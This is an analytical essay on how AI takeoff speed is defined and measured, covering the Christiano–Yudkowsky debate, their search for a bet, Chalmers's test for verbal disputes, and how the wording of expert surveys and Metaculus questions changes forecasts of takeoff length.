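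METR's January note mentions a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, presumably because it could match people on tasks of any length. If so, and AGI arrives on a particular date, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially to reach infinity by then, even if every other measure of AI keeps rising at its usual pace. Measured in hours, a steady approach to human level would look like an explosion, the reverse of what 1 − 1/*y* does to the hyperbola.

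### Computation and labour

Doubling effective compute is equivalent to buying twice as many chips and running the same algorithms, whether a developer starts with a hundred chips or a million. A doubling therefore means the same thing throughout the scale, as long as the old algorithms could in principle have produced the new system. Davidson's framework assumes this, but the assumption fails if some abilities need a new idea that no number of chips can replace.

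The scale is also difficult to read off from actual systems. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute:

*C = k log F + b*

where *F* is training compute and *b* rises as algorithms improve. They put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. With their average *k* of 0.168, the gap is worth about a 500-fold increase in compute. But they estimated *k* separately for three families of Meta's Llama models, and using the highest and lowest of those values changes the answer to about 190-fold or 6,300-fold. Their estimates of how much less compute algorithms need each year are just as wide, from no improvement to a factor of 50.

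This relationship also explains why the same progress can look exponential to one person and steady to another. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, the index gains the same number of points every year. Neither description implies more acceleration than the other, provided that both people know which scale they are using.

Cognitive labour is the amount of work AI can do. Davidson's model can estimate, for example, when AI's cognitive output will exceed that of ten billion people. Unlike the index, this quantity depends on how many copies are running. A company that doubles its chips can run twice as many copies of an AI model and get up to twice the labour, while the model's test scores stay the same. A takeoff could consist largely of such growth, which benchmark scores would not reflect.

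Measuring AI's output as a number of human workers is most meaningful when people could do the same work. For example, an AI that does as much in a day as 1,000 accountants supplies the labour of 1,000 accountants. But this measure, like the progress multiplier, doesn't work when AI makes discoveries that people could never have made. The share of human tasks that AI can do avoids this problem, but it can't rise once AI can do every task that people can.

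### Years of technology per year

Some measures of takeoff count AI's effects instead, and the most familiar is world output. Cotra counts how many years of progress, at the old human pace, happen in each calendar year. Her 2026 essay, published on Planned Obsolescence, applies this measure to physical technology. The baseline is the average pace of discovery and improvement over the last 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. To compare different views, Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work in these fields.

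In a fast takeoff, the count stays close to one at first. AI automates AI research and becomes vastly superhuman within months, but factories and laboratories hardly change. The superhuman AI then needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. Cotra notes that a graph of AI's cognitive ability in the same scenario would rise quickly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029, so whether the takeoff looks sudden depends on the quantity measured.

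In Cotra's slow takeoff, AI has to automate physical work too, including chipmaking, before progress can become self-reinforcing. Physical technology starts to speed up before AI can do all the scientists' work, and the world becomes unrecognisable within a few years of that point. With no takeoff, the fields speed up modestly or continue at their old pace. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger from AI expect no takeoff, even if they also expect something they call AGI quite soon.

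Measuring takeoff speed in years of ordinary technological progress per calendar year is useful because it shows how large an advantage a lead would give. If technology advances 400 years in one year, a project six months ahead has a technological lead of 200 years, which would probably decide any war. If it advances two years in one year, the same six-month lead is equivalent to one year of ordinary progress.

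Measuring it would be much harder. Suppose a battery's capacity has gone from 100 units to 300 in 20 years and reaches 600 a year later. The last year's gain equals 30 years of progress if the old pace was 10 units a year, but less than 13 if it was 5.6% a year. As with discontinuities, somebody has to choose which trend to extrapolate, ideally before seeing the result. A first working example of molecular nanotechnology has no trend to extrapolate, so somebody would have to imagine how long people would have taken to invent it.

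The measured speed also depends on how the fields are combined. If five fields make three years of progress in one year and a sixth makes 100, the average is about 19, the geometric average is about 5 and the median is 3. Cotra does not specify any weights. A government worried about weapons might reasonably use the fastest relevant field, while someone asking how soon ordinary life will change should probably care more about the typical field.

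A panel of engineers could deal with part of this by writing down now what they expect each field to achieve by 2040, 2060 and 2100 without AI. Judges would later compare real products with that list. The panel's forecasts would be guesses, and those for 2100 would be worth very little, but nobody could choose the scale to suit a conclusion. The measure would also need a rule for fields that approach physical limits, since a battery that stores nearly as much energy as chemistry allows cannot improve by another century's worth of progress.

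Even a perfect version of this measure would not measure AI's contribution. Cotra notes that progress might have stagnated without AI, and that AI might only be keeping it at the old pace. The measure would then be one year per year, although AI was responsible for much of the progress. In her fast scenario, it is also about one year per year during the months when AI becomes superhuman, so a government that relied on it would get its first warning very late.

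### When a scale can support a claim

A claim that a quantity is accelerating requires a reason to treat equal increases in it as equivalent, and the curve itself can't supply that reason. For chips, money and working hours, the reason is that people already count and exchange them. The reason must also support the conclusion. When an AI's time horizon (the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in human working time) rises from one hour to two, it saves a customer an extra hour on a suitable task. But METR points out that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI can automate.

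The unit should also keep the same meaning over the whole range. An hour of human work does this reasonably well for software tasks of up to a day. It works less well for projects of several years, because people do these in teams with constant feedback, and it is unclear how much of that help the AI should get. Index points have no comparable meaning outside the index, so a change in their slope needs support from other evidence.

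Two measures give similar estimates of the apparent acceleration of 2024. Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of 1.95, and the doubling time of METR's time horizon may have fallen from seven months to four, a factor of 1.75. A shorter doubling time is a stronger finding than an acceleration in hours, because steady doublings already produce ever larger rises in hours. If the doubling time is falling, the horizon is accelerating on a logarithmic scale too. The two measures are not fully independent, because both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, and AI has improved most on those tasks.

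## How different definitions produce apparent disagreement

The same future can be a slow, moderate or fast takeoff depending on the definition. Suppose that in January 2030, AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. In January 2032, a company has a superhuman coder. In July 2032, it has human-level AI that could readily automate every cognitive task, and in January 2033 it has superintelligence. AI capability stays on its earlier trend throughout. Three companies stay within two months of each other, and none of them ever has more AI capability than everyone else combined. World output grows by 3% a year until the end of 2032, by 10% in 2033 and by 100% in 2034.

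| Measure | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Six months from human-level AI to superintelligence | Moderate |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | The same six months | Fast |
| Davidson, share of tasks | January 2030 to July 2032 | 2.5 years |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | One year |
| Christiano | Output grows by 20% in the four years before it doubles in one | Fast |
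| Davidson, growth in output | Growth passes 5% in 2033 and 20% in 2034 | About one year |
| Continuity | Capability stays on its trend | Continuous |
| Locality | No company outgrows the rest | Not local |

People who use "slow" to mean "continuous" would call this takeoff slow, while people who use Christiano's criterion would call it fast. The two groups could agree about every event and still disagree about which label applies.

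Small changes to the story change some results but not others. If output had grown by 20% a year from 2030 to 2033, it would have doubled over those four years, and the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's criterion even though every date in AI development stayed the same. Locality depends on how fast capability grows as well as how many months separate the companies. If capability doubled every month and both rivals were two months behind, the leader would have four times as much as either rival and twice as much as both together.

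### Two probabilities from one forecaster

Kokotajlo once put the chance of a hard takeoff, in the ordinary sense of the phrase, at 70%, and the chance of a fast takeoff by Christiano's output criterion at about 85%. Both figures came from the same view of the future, so he must have assigned at least about 15 percentage points to futures that he would ordinarily call soft but that count as fast by Christiano's criterion.

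Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30% when he proposed the criterion. That is 40 points below Kokotajlo's 70%, but the two figures use different definitions. When both use the same criterion, the gap is 55 points.

Kokotajlo gave the higher figure because of Bensinger's list of everything that has to happen for a slow takeoff. But some of the 85% may belong in the third category, in which output never doubles in a year. Someone else, guessing Yudkowsky's probabilities, did allow for other outcomes, giving 5% to a soft takeoff, 80% to a hard takeoff and 15% to something else.

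A disagreement about timelines can also look like one about speed. In one online discussion, a commentator said the world was early in a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. A reader replied that recent progress in AI made a fast takeoff more likely by the same definition, because if superintelligence is only a few years away, weaker AI won't have time to spread through the economy and double its output. They shared a definition, so their disagreement was real, but it probably had more to do with how soon superintelligence would arrive than with takeoff speed.

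Participants in another discussion disagreed about whether takeoff had started. One said it hadn't, because AI had made no visible difference to world output. Another thought it had, because AI was already making programmers and mathematicians more productive. Both could be right, since the first was thinking of output and the second of something close to a progress multiplier.

### The word "slow"

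In 2024 Raymond Arnold, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, complained that people were using "slow takeoff" for a takeoff that might end sooner than a "fast" one. He had long assumed the phrase meant a takeoff that lasts longer. Christiano, who had popularised the phrase, happened to expect both a late arrival and smooth progress, which made the two easy to confuse.

Arnold weakly expected a smooth takeoff to take less time on average, because AI would help build better AI throughout. He worried that policymakers who heard "slow" would think they had plenty of time.

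He preferred the terms "smooth" and "sharp" but would have accepted "soft" and "hard". He thought "continuous" and "discontinuous" had too many syllables to catch on. Three years earlier he had abandoned a draft of the same complaint because he couldn't decide which pair to recommend. This time he published anyway and set up a poll whose options included "gradual" and "abrupt", "predictable" and "unpredictable", and "long" and "short".

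These pairs describe different things. One reader cared most about the time between the first AI that could transform the world and AI far beyond any human, which "smooth" doesn't describe. Suppose that transformative AI takes 3 × 10^33 computing operations to train and superintelligence takes 10^34, a little over three times as many. Developers might make that increase in a year just by using more chips, in which case takeoff would be both smooth and short. If computers that powerful are still decades away, the same forecast also has long timelines.

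Another reader objected that even a smooth takeoff could feel abrupt to ordinary people. He suggested calling progress throughout the economy "external" and progress inside a self-improving system "internal". *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides, keeps the word "speed" but separates capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff, as Davidson's report does. In the invented future, that distinction would be enough to explain why Davidson's 2.5 years and Christiano's "fast" don't conflict.

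The most convincing reply to Arnold was that no pair of words is enough. One person uses "slow" to mean more than ten years and another uses it to mean more than six months, and people also disagree about where takeoff begins and ends. The reader who made this point preferred to name a start point and an end point and estimate the time between them. That takes a sentence instead of a word, but it would have prevented most of the misunderstandings above. Arnold is still right that "smooth" is much less likely than "slow" to suggest a length of time.

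### "Slower takeoff means faster progress"

Christiano used this phrase as a heading in his 2018 essay. He argued that people disagree mainly about what will happen before superintelligence, and that a slow takeoff therefore means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Other writers have extended this into an argument that a gradual takeoff brings AGI itself forward. It has four premises:

1. AGI requires the same amount of research progress whether takeoff is gradual or sudden.
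2. In a gradual takeoff, AI is already useful well before AGI.
3. Useful AI speeds up AI research, both by doing some of the work and by attracting money and staff.
4. In a sudden takeoff, AI gives researchers little help until the end.

A graph of the pace of research over time shows why the conclusion follows. The area under the curve up to any date is the total progress by that date. Gradual and sudden takeoffs need the same total progress to reach AGI, so the one with the higher curve reaches it sooner.

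For example, suppose AGI requires 20 years of research by people working without AI. In a sudden takeoff, it arrives in year 20. In a gradual one, research might proceed at that unaided pace for ten years, at twice that pace for the next three, and at four times that pace for one more. This adds up to 10 + 6 + 4 = 20 years of progress, so AGI arrives after 14 years. The calculation works only for the pace of research. Adding up world output or AI capability over time would not measure progress towards AGI.

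The premise that useful AI speeds up AI research is plausible but could be wrong. AI might generate a lot of revenue from advertising or translation without helping researchers much, and companies might move their best researchers to profitable products.

The assumption that AGI requires a fixed amount of research is more problematic, because people who expect a gradual takeoff often also think AGI is harder to build. If every improvement in AI is difficult, takeoff will be gradual and AGI may be a long way off. Someone who thinks explosive growth begins at a low level of capability may expect it to start suddenly and soon.

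Suppose a gradualist thinks AGI requires 40 years of research at the human pace. AI doesn't speed up research for the first ten years, then makes it twice as fast as the human pace for ten years and four times as fast after that. AGI arrives after 22.5 years. That is far sooner than the 40 years it would take without AI's help, but still later than the 20 years expected by the believer in sudden takeoff in the earlier example.

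In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky calls Christiano's use of "sooner" disingenuous because it measures from the wrong date. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI to have large effects later, counting from the present. They expect those effects "sooner" only relative to when superintelligence becomes possible, and that date depends on what one believes about AI. In the graph Yudkowsky would draw, the slow curve begins to rise shortly before the fast one peaks, and reaches its own peak later.

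| What the two forecasts have in common | Which has large effects from AI first |
|---|---|
| The date of superintelligence | Gradual takeoff |
| The amount of research that AGI requires | Gradual takeoff, if AI helps with research |
| Nothing | Either |

Christiano's claim is correct if the two forecasts share a date for superintelligence. It is also correct if they share an estimate of how hard AGI is and the other premises hold. Yudkowsky's objection is about the forecasts people actually make, which often share neither the date nor the estimate. Both of them can be right, but "slower takeoff means faster progress" is a misleading summary for anyone who wants to know which side expects AI to change the world first.

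### A test for disputes about words

Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* gives a method for finding out how much of an argument is about language. A dispute is verbal if it arises entirely because the two sides disagree about what some expression means. In his best-known example, taken from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue about whether he has gone round the squirrel. They agree on where the man and the squirrel were at every moment, so once they distinguish the two meanings of "go round", they have nothing left to argue about.

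Separating two meanings is harder when nobody has clear definitions, so Chalmers recommends banning the disputed word. The two sides then look for a claim that was part of the original dispute and that they still disagree about when they state it without the word. As a rough guide, a claim was part of the dispute if settling it would also settle the original question. If they find such a claim, the dispute was at least partly about the world. Otherwise it was probably verbal, although a language might occasionally have no other words for what they mean.

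Two people who agree on every date and growth rate in a hypothetical future have nothing left to argue about if they can't say "takeoff", "slow" or "fast". The argument over "slower takeoff means faster progress" is only partly verbal, because even without those words the two sides may still disagree about how much research AGI requires and how much AI will help with it.

Forecasters may need to repeat the test, because those who replace "takeoff" with "the time from AGI to superintelligence" may still mean different things by AGI, especially if one of them has a weak definition in mind. They should then stop using "AGI" as well and describe what the AI can do. Alternatively, they can keep the disputed word and number its meanings, as Kokotajlo more or less did when he gave a separate probability for each definition.

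Chalmers also points out that an agreement can be merely verbal. Suppose one person expects an AI to kill everyone before it has made any difference to the economy, and another expects safe AI products to speed up economic growth, within two years, from its ordinary rate to one at which output doubles every year. Both could say that takeoff will be fast, and they would need to ban the word "fast" to discover that they expect very different things.

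The method can miss some verbal disputes. Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, argues that accounts like Chalmers's, which focus on the meaning of the disputed statement, don't cover every verbal dispute in philosophy. The method is also less useful when one side rejects the terms the other wants to use instead, as happened when Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff in 2021.

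### What was left of the 2021 debate

*MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* describes the debate as Christiano's "soft takeoff" against Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff", but the length of the takeoff is a smaller part of the dispute than these labels suggest. In a follow-up conversation with both of them, Cotra recalled that Yudkowsky had allowed for anything from two hours to a couple of years to get from subhuman to superhuman AI. Christiano expected roughly a couple of years and ruled out two hours. Cotra thought that much of the disagreement was about how much impact earlier systems would have.

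Christiano then suggested asking how long a given AI would take to "foom", or improve itself explosively, without human help. He and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that could foom in two years would come before one that could foom in two hours, but they disagreed about whether the gap between them would clearly be more than two years. If it were, the slower AI would have time to finish before the faster one arrived. Otherwise, the faster one could finish first.

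Christiano's natural guess was that the time an AI needs to improve itself halves every year. Two years is 8,760 times as long as two hours, or about 13 halvings, so at that rate people would build an AI that needs two hours about 13 years after one that needs two years. Yudkowsky thought there might be a threshold. An AI that can't improve itself at all would need infinite time, and Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expected this time to drop from infinity to something quite short, while Christiano expected it to drop to something long and then keep falling. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main disagreement.

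One of Yudkowsky's examples of a threshold is a nuclear chain reaction. Over 10,000 generations, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, but grows about 22,000-fold if the factor is 1.001. He also argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10% of the effect on their environment.

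Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees to be useful, whereas developers will make early AI systems as useful as they can. Yudkowsky thought human evolution still showed that a small change in design can produce much broader abilities. Yudkowsky's examples show that a threshold is possible, but not that AI development will reach one. Christiano's reply weakens the comparison with chimpanzees without ruling out a threshold.

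Christiano and Yudkowsky also had trouble agreeing on what to measure. Christiano wanted to compare the speed of AI-driven research with that of human research, and Yudkowsky asked what would go on the vertical axis. Christiano suggested the amount of computation needed for a given task, which Yudkowsky thought would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important. Because they had not agreed on a measure, they could not tell whether they disagreed about how it would change over time.

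### The search for a bet

A bet is a stricter version of Chalmers's test because the two sides have to write down exactly what would settle it. In 2021 Christiano was eager to bet, partly because he was frustrated by Yudkowsky's claim that events kept surprising people who shared Christiano's views.

Christiano and Yudkowsky started with Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Christiano expected its income to rise quickly to less than $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if the technology had stagnated for five years or become ubiquitous in two. They considered betting on whether income would grow smoothly or in jumps, but Yudkowsky pointed out that competition could keep a company's income low even if its product became far more valuable.

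Christiano proposed a bet that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would count in Christiano's favour if AI had clearly caused it. But Yudkowsky could win only if the catastrophe came first, and he would then be unable to collect.

Another problem was that each thought his own view fit the present world. Yudkowsky imagined them choosing a trend to bet on and then finding that they both expected it to continue.

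When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the subject, they considered a bet on whether AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, before world output grew by a sustained 7% a year. Christiano put the chance at one in three and guessed that Yudkowsky would put it above 90%. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that a proof before the end of the world was even 50% likely. He was confident mainly that the growth wouldn't happen. Because the bet combined two predictions, it made him look much more confident of a proof than he was. Christiano later said that an early proof would not surprise him much either.

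The most promising idea was to bet on the size of individual innovations. Christiano said that within a few years he would be very surprised if a single clever idea helped as much as quadrupling the computation. The transformer, the design behind most large language models, had easily exceeded that gain in 2017. By his reading of the original paper, it cut the computation needed for translation by a factor of about 100 for English to German and about ten for English to French. He didn't expect further gains that large, but Yudkowsky did.

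Even this bet would have needed careful wording. Christiano predicted that no established measure would jump, and that Yudkowsky would point instead to some new application that nobody had been measuring. Christiano would reply that the application was not very valuable, while Yudkowsky would see it as a small example of how AGI might arrive.

The remaining question is whether AI just short of the decisive level already has large effects. Suppose the superintelligence of January 2033 in the invented future can take over the world. Christiano would expect the AI of a year or two earlier to have been able to do much the same things more slowly, so someone would already have used it to gain enormous wealth or military power. Yudkowsky would find it quite possible that the earlier AI was impressive at programming but had no decisive use. He also expects regulation to block many uses, so the two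 could agree about what an AI can do and still disagree about its effects.

Christiano and Yudkowsky each named signs that would favour the other's view. Christiano's included AI that could fully replace human programmers while total investment in improving it was still small. Yudkowsky said that spending more than $50 billion to train one model would be slight evidence for Christiano's view, and spending $10 trillion would be strong evidence.

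However, heavy investment could not settle the question by itself. Yudkowsky allows for a world that spends trillions on AI while a small project builds the decisive system by trying something different. The spending would count strongly against his view only if it went into the kind of AI that later turned out to be decisive, and nobody could be sure of that in advance.

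## Wording of takeoff questions in surveys and forecasting platforms

Small changes to a question about takeoff can move the answers by decades. In the usual survey question, experts assume that human-level AI exists and estimate how likely something much more powerful is within a fixed number of years.

### What the surveys asked

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, receiving 170 replies from 549 invitations. They asked how likely it was that AI able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" would be followed within two years, and within 30 years, by AI that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median estimates were 10% and 75%, respectively.

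Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts thought a fast takeoff unlikely, but their survey's 10% figure is not an estimate of the probability of what Bostrom's book calls a fast takeoff. The book classes a takeoff of a year or two as moderate, and it puts the end of takeoff at a far higher level of capability than the survey does.

Müller and Bostrom later recognised that "most professions" could mean either more than half of all professions or the professions that most people work in. AI that could replace drivers, shop assistants and clerks, but not the members of hundreds of small professions, might qualify only under the second reading.

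The overall median of 75% depends heavily on who replied. The median was 90% among people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, 60% among participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, 55% among members of the Greek AI association and 50% among the most-cited AI researchers. The first group supplied 72 of the 170 replies, which pulled the overall median well above those of the other three.

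*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares AI Impacts' surveys of published AI researchers from 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, but fewer than 300 answered each takeoff question. The start point is when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which is a stricter condition than Müller and Bostrom's.

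The surveys include three questions about what happens after AI reaches human level. One is about AI that is "vastly better than humans at all professions", in AI Impacts' wording. Another is whether machine intelligence will make the rate of global technological improvement "dramatically increase (e.g., by a factor of ten)". The table gives the median answers to these two questions, with those from Müller and Bostrom's survey in the first row.

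| Survey | What follows human-level AI | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 30 years | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | AI greatly surpasses every human in most professions | 10% | 75% | 170 |
| 2016 | AI is vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 50% | 213–214 |
| 2022 | The same | 10% | 60% | 371 |
| 2023 | The same | 10% | 60% | 281–282 |
| 2016 | Technological progress speeds up dramatically | 20% | 80% | 225 |
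| 2022 | The same | 20% | 80% | 339 |
| 2023 | The same | 20% | 80% | 297–298 |

Grace and colleagues describe these as two framings of one question about an intelligence explosion, but respondents thought a dramatic speed-up of technology was twice as likely within two years as vastly superhuman AI. The difference is reasonable, because millions of AIs only slightly better than people could speed up technology enormously. The factor of ten is also only an example of a dramatic increase, so someone who expected progress to become four times as fast could have given a high probability.

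The remaining question presents the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress will accelerate, including progress in AI. According to the argument, in less than five years this feedback "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". Respondents rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". The median answer was 41–60% in all three surveys, in which 232, 386 and 299 people answered the question.

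In a caption, Grace and colleagues treat these answers as forecasts that progress will become more than ten times faster within five years of human-level AI. But the argument uses the word "could", so someone may accept it while doubting that feedback will have this effect. The argument also assumes that AI does nearly all research, whereas the survey's definition of human-level AI requires only that it be able to.

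The median could also have fallen to 21–40% if a few respondents had answered differently. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 12% of the 2016 respondents thought the argument quite likely to be correct, 17% likely and 21% about even, while 24% thought it unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. In rounded figures, half chose "about even" or a more likely option, and half chose "unlikely" or "quite unlikely".

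None of these questions gives a median takeoff length. If the chance of vastly superhuman AI is 10% after two years and 60% after 30, linear interpolation puts the median at about 24 years, while interpolation on a logarithmic time scale puts it at about 17.

The format of the question may matter even more. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated the chance of human-level AI by fixed dates, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years. The other half named the years by which the chance would be 10%, 50% and 90%, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years. The two-year and 30-year questions about takeoff all use fixed dates, so asking people to name the years instead might have led them to forecast much shorter takeoffs.

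### All tasks and all occupations

Forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys also depended heavily on how human-level AI was described. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the year in which the combined forecasts reached a 50% probability for each description.

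| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, since the gap appeared in every survey and the 2023 figures come from 1,714 and 774 people.

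Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why respondents answered the questions about tasks and occupations differently. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents reached the question about all occupations after considering truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after trying to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. They may also not have thought of physical work until they read "occupations", or may have imagined businesses actually replacing people, although both questions include an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption.

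Questions about takeoff also have this problem, because someone who pictures a more advanced AI at the starting point will probably expect a shorter wait for superintelligence.

A small change to the definition of human-level AI can make surveys hard to compare. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, defines human-level AI as machines that can do "every or almost every task" people can do now. With the word "almost", takeoff can begin before AI can do the few hardest tasks. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) lists this among many changes from the 2016 survey.

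### Questions about economic growth

Forecasting platforms need a rule for deciding which forecasts were right. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, applies Christiano's criterion in *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), which asks whether world output will double over a four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. The combined forecast from 221 people gave a 57% chance that the four-year doubling would come first. Forecasting closes in 2030, and the answer is due in 2050.

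AI Impacts takes "before" in this question to mean that the four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling begins. If the four-year doubling only had to end before the one-year doubling ended, even a very sudden change would count as a slow takeoff. For example, if output grew by 3% a year and then doubled at a steady rate over the next year, it would complete a four-year doubling about seven weeks before the end of that year.

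The question also needs a rule for the third category of futures, in which output never doubles in one year. The answer could be "yes" if output has doubled over four years by 2050. Otherwise, the answer could be "no", or the question could be void.

Another forecast suggests that people may have read the question conditionally. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked for the chance of any four-year doubling before 2050, and 92 forecasters put it at 43%. A slow takeoff requires such a doubling. If a world without a four-year doubling counted as a "no", the chance of a slow takeoff by 2050 could not be more than 43%, but the slow takeoff forecast was 57%.

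The two groups of forecasters may have disagreed, or the 57% may apply only to worlds in which output does double over four years. In the second case, the overall chance of a slow takeoff by 2050 would be about 25% (0.57 × 0.43), with an 18% chance of a four-year doubling without a slow takeoff and a 57% chance of no four-year doubling. Anyone who quoted the original 57% as the probability of a slow takeoff by 2050 would then be overstating it by more than a factor of two.

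Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) uses the other version of Christiano's criterion. The forecast from 45 people was 61%, and the question is due to resolve at the end of 2049. An eight-year doubling requires growth of only about 9% a year, so the 61% may include futures in which growth rises modestly and output never doubles in two years.

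Other questions measure growth from the arrival of AGI. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow by at* (2020) is about whether world GDP will grow by 30% in at least one of the 15 years after human-level AI. The forecast was 58%. The question is due to resolve in 2100, so it covers the full 15 years only if human-level AI arrives by about 2085. A year of 30% growth before human-level AI wouldn't count.

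In Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world* (2021), forecasters estimated the number of years between AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% higher than in every previous year. Answers could range from −50 to 50, so forecasters could predict that the growth would come before AGI, which a scale starting at zero would not allow. The median was about four years, and the lower quartile was about −2. The title does not make clear whether a positive number means that growth comes before or after AGI, though forecasters probably meant after. If so, they gave at least a 25% chance to growth coming first.

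On the prediction-market site Manifold, the question *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single* lists World Bank and International Monetary Fund figures as the main sources for deciding whether output has risen more than 30% above its highest earlier level.

### Questions about superintelligence

casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked Metaculus users how long it would take to get from weak AGI to superintelligence. The median was 42 months in November 2024, 30 in July 2025 and 33 in October 2025. Forecasting closes in 2150, and the answer is due in 2200.

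The definition of superintelligence that accompanies this kind of question is less demanding than Bostrom's in that AI only has to match the best humans, but more demanding in that it must do so at any task people could do in 2021, including professional sport and cooking. The AI may design other systems to do these tasks, and it qualifies if it could learn or invent the ability within seven days. A system that surpassed every scientist but could not design a robot that plays football as well as the best professionals might not qualify, so the forecast partly depends on how quickly robots improve.

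Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) also starts when a weak AGI is created, but ends with a "superintelligent oracle", a term that usually means an AI that only answers questions. In October 2025, its median forecast was 22 months, ten months shorter than the median for superintelligence.

The length of a takeoff interval also depends on its start point. Metaculus distinguishes weakly general AI from the "first general AI system", which has harder tests. According to Longterm Wiki, the general system must pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges try to expose it as a machine, and must be able to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Metaculus administrators decide whether the conversation test was well designed. An interval that began with the general system would presumably be much shorter than one that began with weakly general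 AI.

Some questions are resolved by people's opinions instead of a test. Manifold has a market on whether superintelligence will follow AGI within six months, and polls its users every month to decide when each has arrived. The polls don't define either term, which avoids arguments over technical criteria. However, the market would measure the time between two shifts in opinion, which could happen because a single impressive product persuades users that both have arrived, or because users gradually change what they mean by the words.

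*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* covers a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which one question depended on whether Nick Bostrom affirmed that AGI existed. Naming a single judge makes the rule simple, but forecasters then have to predict his standards, whether he would be willing to make an announcement, and whether he will be alive to make it.

One definition applied to the tournament's forecasts counts AI as AGI if cheap systems can fully replace human labour, or if AI causes an equally profound transformation. This would be a poor starting point for measuring the time from AGI to rapid growth, because the AI could count as AGI because of that growth. The tournament also asked whether world output would ever exceed its previous record by more than 15% in a year. Output growing at 15% a year doubles in about five years, so it could pass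 that threshold without ever doubling in four.

### Deadlines that remove slow takeoffs

A question that counts only takeoffs completed by its end date can make takeoff seem faster than it is, especially if human-level AI arrives close to that date. Suppose human-level AI is certain to arrive in 2040, and takeoff is equally likely to last 1, 2, 5, 15 or 40 years. The median is five years. If the question ends in 2050, it excludes the 15-year and 40-year cases, and the median falls to two years. If human-level AI instead arrives in 2048, only the one-year and two-year cases remain, and the median is 18 months.

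In a question about timelines, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the year by which they would be 90% confident of human-level AI. The median was 2075, but this excluded the 28 people (16.5%) who answered "never". If "never" counted as later than any year, the median would move to about the 60th percentile of the dates given. Davidson similarly shortens his median takeoff by excluding simulations unfinished by 2100.

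Metaculus handles long takeoffs better because its scale for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence, which stops at 600 months, has a separate category for anything longer. In November 2024, casens' question had 10.7% of the probability in that category. Leaving the category out would have lowered the median from 42 months to about 32, assuming probability was spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between the lower quartile and the median. Including it keeps the median correct, although it doesn't show how far beyond 600 months those forecasters expected the takeoff to last.

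The scale's lower end is one day, so the shortest of Bostrom's fast takeoffs all fall into a single category. Forecasters gave that category a probability of only 2.1%.

### Subtracting one median from another

If the median date for AGI is 2035 and the median date for superintelligence is 2040, the median length of takeoff isn't necessarily five years. The table shows two invented forecasts, each with three equally likely futures.

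| | AGI | Superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 2030 | 2040 | 10 |
| | 2035 | 2036 | 1 |
| | 2045 | 2046 | 1 |
| **Median of A** | **2035** | **2040** | **1** |
| Forecast B | 2030 | 2038 | 8 |
| | 2036 | 2037 | 1 |
| | 2037 | 2045 | 8 |
| **Median of B** | **2036** | **2038** | **8** |

In forecast A, the median dates are five years apart, but the median takeoff lasts one year. In forecast B, the median dates are two years apart, but the median takeoff lasts eight years. The median dates can come from different possible futures, so the gap between them may be a takeoff length that nobody expects.

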